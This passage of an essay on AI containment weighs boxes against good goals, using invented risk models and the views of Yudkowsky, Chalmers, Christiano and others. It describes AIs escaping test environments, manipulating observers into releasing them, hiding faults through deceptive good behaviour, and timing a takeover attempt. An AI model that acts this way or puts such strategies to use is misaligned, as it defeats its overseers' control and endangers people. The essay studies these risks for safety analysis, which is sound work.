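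Yudkowsky also tried to make the architecture correctable. He wanted the AI to regard its whole design as the product of its makers' intentions, and to treat any departure from those intentions as a typo. Someone who means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" corrects it. Likewise, if the makers came to believe that the whole architecture had been a mistake, the AI should understand why and rewrite itself as they should have written it. But it would do this only if it already wanted to be what they should have built. He called that desire the seed, or core, of Friendliness, and his design had no way to restore it if it was missing. He called his conclusions about this part of the theory very tentative.

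So the objection still applies to the core. Moving the single trial to the core does have advantages, because a core is smaller than a complete account of human values, and mistakes outside it become survivable. A more intelligent AI is harder to keep in a box, but if its core is right, it should also be better at finding and repairing errors in its goals.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a box has a 1 per cent chance of failing during the first stage of an AI's growth, and that chance doubles at each stage. The box has a 49 per cent chance of lasting six stages, an 18 per cent chance of lasting seven, and no chance of lasting eight. Suppose also that an AI with the right core has a 1 per cent chance of ruining its goals at the first stage, and that chance halves at each stage. The AI then has a 98 per cent chance of keeping good goals indefinitely. If the makers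 have only a 30 per cent chance of getting the core right, their overall chance of success is about 29 per cent. They would do better to rely on the box if the AI must stay safe for six stages or fewer, and on its goals if it must stay safe for longer.

The makers can work on both the box and the goals, because an escape is a disaster only if the AI's goals are bad. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the chance that both have happened by the end of the sixth stage is about 36 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the box alone and 71 per cent for the goals alone. Makers who work on the goals first therefore still have reason to keep the box, unless building it takes time or money they need for the goals.

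## What delay is worth when progress is slower

Makers who keep an AI in a box while they work on its goals are using the box to gain time. The Institute's writers thought the time would be too short to matter, which is reasonable if an AI goes from controllable to uncontainable in weeks or hours. If that change takes years, the same box might hold for months or longer. The delay could then be well worth having, depending on what the makers can get done before the box fails.

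### What a month buys

Suppose the makers know their AI has a fault that takes three years to repair. A box that holds for one month doesn't help them unless they were already within a month of finishing. If the repair takes a week, the same box gives them time to do it and check the result.

Usually the makers know neither what is wrong nor how long the repair will take, so a delay only changes the odds. The numbers in the following illustration are invented. An AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it gets out today. In the first case, all the risk comes from one deep fault, such as the lack of any workable theory of what goals to give the AI. The repair takes five years on average, and until the makers find it, they are as likely to find it in one month as in the next. In the second case, the risk comes from many small faults, and each month of watching the boxed AI teaches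 the makers enough to remove a quarter of the risk that is left. After *t* months, the remaining risk is

one deep fault: 0.5 × e^(−*t*/60)

many small faults: 0.5 × 0.75^*t*

| Length of delay | Risk with one deep fault | Risk with many small faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 month | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| 6 months | 45.2% | 8.9% |
| 1 year | 40.9% | 1.6% |
| 5 years | 18.4% | under 0.1% |

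The first month of delay lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points with the deep fault and by 12.5 with the small ones. Getting the risk below 2 per cent takes about 16 years in the first case and one year in the second. But as the small faults run out, each month of delay removes less risk than the one before. The twelfth month removes only about 0.5 points, compared with 0.7 for the deep fault. Makers who expect mostly small faults can therefore do well with a box that holds for a few months. Those who expect a deep fault need one that holds for decades, and few people have claimed that a box could last that long.

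Both calculations assume that the AI stays the same during the delay, but a seed AI would change. Suppose that in the second case, the AI's growth adds 5 points of new risk at the end of every month. The risk then falls towards 20 per cent but never below it. If growth adds 15 points a month, the risk rises towards 60 per cent, and the makers are worse off for every month they leave the AI running. Delay reduces the risk only if growth adds less than 12.5 points a month, the amount that the first month's lessons remove. A box is therefore much more useful if the makers can also pause the AI inside it, as Yudkowsky's improvements counter was meant to do.

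Competition also limits the value of a delay. If a careless rival will finish in six months, a careful project has only six months to use what it learns, even if its box could hold the AI for longer.

### People who defended partial restraint

On 13 June 2002, between Yudkowsky's first and second role-played games, Eugen Leitl defended restraint on the Extropians list, though he did not claim that it would be completely effective. He wanted to hold back research on superhuman AI until people could upload their minds to computers, so that the first uploaded people could protect the rest. Another member, Rafal Smigrodzki, liked this plan better than Yudkowsky's but thought Yudkowsky was right. He wrote that it might be impossible to slow the research for long enough, so the best course was to "escape forward" and build a Friendly AI on purpose. He asked Leitl what laws a slowdown would need,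 and how many policemen and soldiers.

Leitl said he had no time for a proper analysis but listed some measures. Governments should make vendors liable for insecure systems and break up the computing monopolies. Someone should build networks that operators could watch in real time and divide into sealed parts. The authorities should track published research, hardware purchases and competent AI researchers, and allow dangerous research only under strict containment rules. "None of above guarantees anything", he wrote, but they would reduce the risks, with side effects he considered tolerable and sometimes beneficial. He thought the danger from a lone inventor who left no traces was about the same as that from a lone bioterrorist who manages to kill billions.

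Only one of these measures is a box. Most of them are meant to leave an escaped or secretly built AI with fewer computers to take over, which weakens the premise that nobody can reverse an escape. Leitl's plan is therefore less vulnerable to a single failure than one that relies on a sealed room. Its weakness is that it needs a long delay, because uploading was a distant prospect in 2002 and still is. As with the deep fault in the illustration, a few extra months would help very little. The plan would require watching researchers and purchases for decades, and many people would find that less tolerable than he did.

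The philosopher David Chalmers at first expected more from confinement. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog account of a talk he gave that year, he considered four ways to keep improving an AI's intelligence. He thought that programming it directly was very hard, that learning was still hard, and that emulating a human brain would not lead much further. He considered simulated evolution the most plausible route. He argued that it was also the safest, because it could take place in a virtual world that people had created and could monitor. One of his rules was "no red pills", after the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill lets people out of a simulation.

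By 2010, Chalmers had concluded that a perfectly leakproof world was impossible or at least pointless, partly for the familiar reason that makers gain nothing from an AI they cannot observe. He also realised that information must not leak in. An AI that had read human texts could model human psychology and then, without speaking to its observers, behave in whatever way would make them let it out. It would learn something about its designers even from the design of the virtual world. He wrote that a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would.

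Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds, because he thought the prospects were much better with AIs at or a little above the human level. People could watch such systems, at least for a time, without giving them any control over the real world, and he considered this almost certainly safer than building them with physical bodies. If the makers disliked what they saw, they could leave the system in isolation. Chalmers thought switching it off might be a form of genocide if the AIs inside were conscious, but the makers could slow its clock while they worked on other systems in other worlds. If they liked what they saw, they could lower the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later giving the AI access to the real world and to its own code. He also suggested giving the first AIs a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before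 the next one came. This resembles Yudkowsky's controlled ascent.

Chalmers did not present any of this as a replacement for good goals. He called provably Friendly AI an ideal to aim for, but thought it optimistic to expect that the first human-level AI would come from such a heavily constrained approach. If he was right, the makers of the first systems would have some evidence but no proof that their AI's goals were good, so they would gain more from a period of observation than makers who had a proof. One part of his plan does not fit today's language models, which start with the information he wanted to keep out.

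Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) also took restraint seriously in *Thinking inside the box*, partly because the alternative was so difficult. Anders Sandberg was the list member who had proposed a role-played box game with a committee ten years earlier. The three wrote that making a superintelligence safe in general had "proven to be considerably harder than expected", so they looked instead at an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They found considerable problems with this narrow approach too, and judged that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

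Their reasoning makes a box more necessary but less likely to be enough. If safe goals are harder to design than people had thought, the makers are more likely to face a capable AI whose goals they do not trust, and they will want to contain it. But fixing its goals will also take longer, so they will make less progress in each month that the box holds.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2014) sorted proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of fields, by time frame. It listed confinement, Oracle AI and regulation among the most promising responses for the medium term. For the long term, it preferred having an AI learn human values or giving it a human-like design. On this view, a box serves only to delay, and its makers still need a long-term solution to work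 on while it holds. The survey also made a point it called frequently forgotten, that making some AGIs safe is not enough. A plan has to ensure that most or nearly all AGIs are safe, or stop the others from doing considerable harm. A box restrains only the AI inside it, so even a perfect box can't delay the harm that a less careful project's AI might do.

Around 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, included containment in a research agenda, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. The survey draws on MIRI's technical agenda and thanks Yudkowsky, among many others, for comments. It says containers could be useful if researchers have not solved the problem of giving an AI the right goals or of keeping control over it. It adds that even if both problems seem to be solved, anyone testing a potential superintelligence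 should still use extra safeguards. This is close to the 2001 view that a young Friendly AI should agree to run in a box.

The survey asks for containers that AI builders would want to use and that would not slow their work much, whereas Yudkowsky had expected strict security to be very slow. A restraint that hinders builders little can be worth having even for a short delay, and a project under competitive pressure is less likely to abandon it. The survey also proposes that researchers repeat the AI-box experiment and document the strategies on both sides, which would supply the kind of record that Yudkowsky had refused to publish. It further suggests that they study how governments prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

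Its main doubt is about what happens when people start using an AI that they have contained well but do not trust. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, it warns that such an AI may have disguised itself, and it suggests that catching the first thought of deception may matter more than the container. In terms of the illustration, the makers learn less from each month of observation if the AI hides its faults, and a long delay without insight into the AI may be worth less than a short delay with that insight.

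### Escapes that people survived

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and reached outside systems. Both then paused some of their work and added safeguards.

These cases support the claim that boxes are unreliable. They also show that an AI need not be a superintelligence, or anything near Vinge's prisoner, to escape an environment its makers believed was closed. But they count against the claim that every escape is final, at least for systems of this ability, because the developers could still change the AIs, the test environments and their own procedures before going on.

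Yudkowsky's 2001 claim was about an AI past the takeoff threshold, so a survivable escape by a weaker one does not refute it. But people who argue from that claim often treat an escape and a catastrophe as the same event, and in 2026 an escape happened without a catastrophe. Whether an escape is final depends on what the AI can do outside the box and what it encounters there. Makers can influence what it can do by not running AIs beyond a certain ability, and governments and companies can influence what it encounters through measures like those on Leitl's list.

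A warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and in these cases the developers did. A pause of weeks is long enough to close a known hole in a test environment, but far too short to work out what goals a much more capable AI should have, if that is a deep problem.

### A single chance without a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky later gave a version of the argument that does not need a hard takeoff. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists reasons why he expected AGI to kill everyone, and the third concerns the "first critical try" at alignment, the later name for the problem of making an AI do what its makers intend without causing disaster. He argued that at some level of ability, running an unaligned AI kills everyone on Earth. The makers can learn from weaker systems before that, but alignment has to work the first time they run an AI at the dangerous level, because a failure would kill them before they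 could learn from it.

This argument does not depend on how long the AI took to reach that level, so the dispute over the speed of self-improvement does not settle it. Yudkowsky still thought that events might move too fast for people to react easily, and mentioned that the program AlphaZero had surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing itself. But in the 2022 version, speed is no longer a premise, though it makes a bad situation worse.

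The box has also become less important. Yudkowsky listed several ways for an AI to count as dangerous. His first example was an AI that can build a nanotechnology device and has its makers' explicit authorisation to do so, which means it has no box to escape from. Another AI might be able to break out onto the Internet and pay someone to assemble the ingredients of such a device, or build something smarter than itself on machines it had hacked. An AI might also understand people well enough to operate them like machinery through any two-way channel. The single chance begins when the makers rely on an AI that could kill them, whether they let it out or it got out by itself.

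Yudkowsky distinguished the time limit facing AI's makers from their lack of retries, and delay affects the two differently. He thought that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, so if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone the deadline. He wrote that the time limit would be a huge threat by historical standards even if the makers had unlimited safe retries within it, and so would having only one try, even with unlimited time beforehand. Holding every developer back would extend the time limit, but it would help with the lack of retries only by allowing more preparation.

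How much that preparation would help depends on what kind of problem alignment is, and Yudkowsky's picture of it is much closer to the deep fault than to the small ones. He said that nothing on his list was impossible in principle. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because the ideas that really work would turn out to be simple. He compared this to the formula that each unit in a neural network applies to its input. For decades, researchers mostly used a complicated and fragile formula called the sigmoid. They later found that a much simpler one, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, works far better. He expected the makers of AGI to have only similarly complicated and fragile methods when they reached their critical try.

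If Yudkowsky is right, a delay of a few months is nearly worthless, though several decades might be enough. That is a reason for much longer and wider restraint than any box could provide. His claim is also a forecast of how hard the problem is, whereas the assumptions of 2001 were made out of caution. He no longer asked for proof or for an exact match with human values. He would have accepted a powerful AGI that did its task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought current methods were not on course to achieve even that.

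### Whether lessons from weak AIs carry over

The critical try would be much less frightening if makers could rehearse it. *AGI Ruin* extends the old doubt about tests on weaker AIs to training. Makers cannot train an AI by letting it kill people and then correcting it, so good behaviour has to carry over from a level of ability where mistakes are survivable. Some problems may not appear at that level, and others may seem fixed and then return.

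Yudkowsky roughly estimated how many alignment problems might appear late. One such problem is an AI that deliberately behaves better than its goals warrant in order to deceive its makers. He reasoned that people who know nothing else should guess that this problem comes about in the middle of the order in which problems appear. Around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would then appear only after the AI had begun to deceive. The makers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but this would be enough only if they foresaw all of them, succeeded in producing them, and found solutions that still worked on the superintelligence itself. The guess about the middle only reflects ignorance, and no count of actual problems supports it.

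Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that engineers can test their methods only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but need them to work after that point. One of their comparisons is with space probes, which nobody can go and repair once they have left the Earth. Probes are a good example of how tests on the ground can fail to predict what happens in flight. But engineers survive the loss of a probe and learn from it, which has made later probes more reliable. The comparison shows why a single launch is hard, but not how hard it would be if nobody had ever been able to launch a second time, a situation with no good precedent.

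They are also pessimistic because they expect people to neglect the problem. Kraus (2025), in a review of the book, cites an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". If people will not try hard, extra time is worth little whatever the nature of the problem, and the remedy would be to persuade them to use the time.

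The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* shortly after it appeared, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He accepted that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but objected that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the different claim that people cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thought researchers could get plenty of feedback about what works and use something more like ordinary research and development. They already had toy models of alignment failures to practise on. He conceded that there was no guarantee the problem could be solved, since people took it up because it is important, not because it looked tractable.

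The objection is partly unfair as a description of *AGI Ruin*, which says plainly in its item on the critical try that weaker systems can teach people a great deal. Yudkowsky's claim was that they would not teach enough. The disagreement is therefore about how much they can teach. In the earlier illustration with many small faults, a quarter of the risk disappears each month. If a fifth of the original risk instead comes from faults that only a stronger AI will show, a year's delay leaves a risk of 11 per cent rather than 1.6. If half the risk is hidden in this way, a year's delay leaves 26 per cent. In either case, a second year removes less than 1.5 percentage points, because the makers have already learned nearly everything that a weak AI can teach them. In effect, Christiano holds that the hidden share is small or that experiments can make it smaller, while Yudkowsky holds that it is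 large.

Slow progress should reduce the hidden share somewhat. If each AI is only slightly more capable than the last, the strongest one that is still safe to test will closely resemble the first dangerous one. If capability instead jumped from far below the dangerous level to far above it, the makers would have no similar AI to study first.

The resemblance may not help with one kind of fault. *AGI Ruin* suggests that some problems could first appear when the AI sees that it could successfully kill and replace its programmers. Imagine an AI with bad goals that plans ahead. It values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0, and continued good behaviour at 60, so it will attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If its makers increase its ability so gradually that this chance rises from zero by one percentage point a month, they will see five years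 of good behaviour, and the first attempt they see will probably succeed. At half the speed, they would see ten years of good behaviour, but the first attempt would still probably succeed.

The result changes if the AI has less to gain by waiting. An AI that expects its makers to replace it next month might value continued good behaviour at only 2. It would then make its attempt even with a 3 per cent chance of success, and 97 such attempts in 100 would fail. An AI that overestimated its chances would also reveal itself early. The makers could study these failures, and slower progress would give them more time to do so before an AI arrived that could win. The escapes of 2026 are evidence that at least one dangerous behaviour, leaving a test environment for outside systems, can appear while AIs are still too weak to make the harm irreversible. They are not evidence about an AI that is patient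 and judges its chances well, because such an AI would look the same as one with good goals until it made its attempt.
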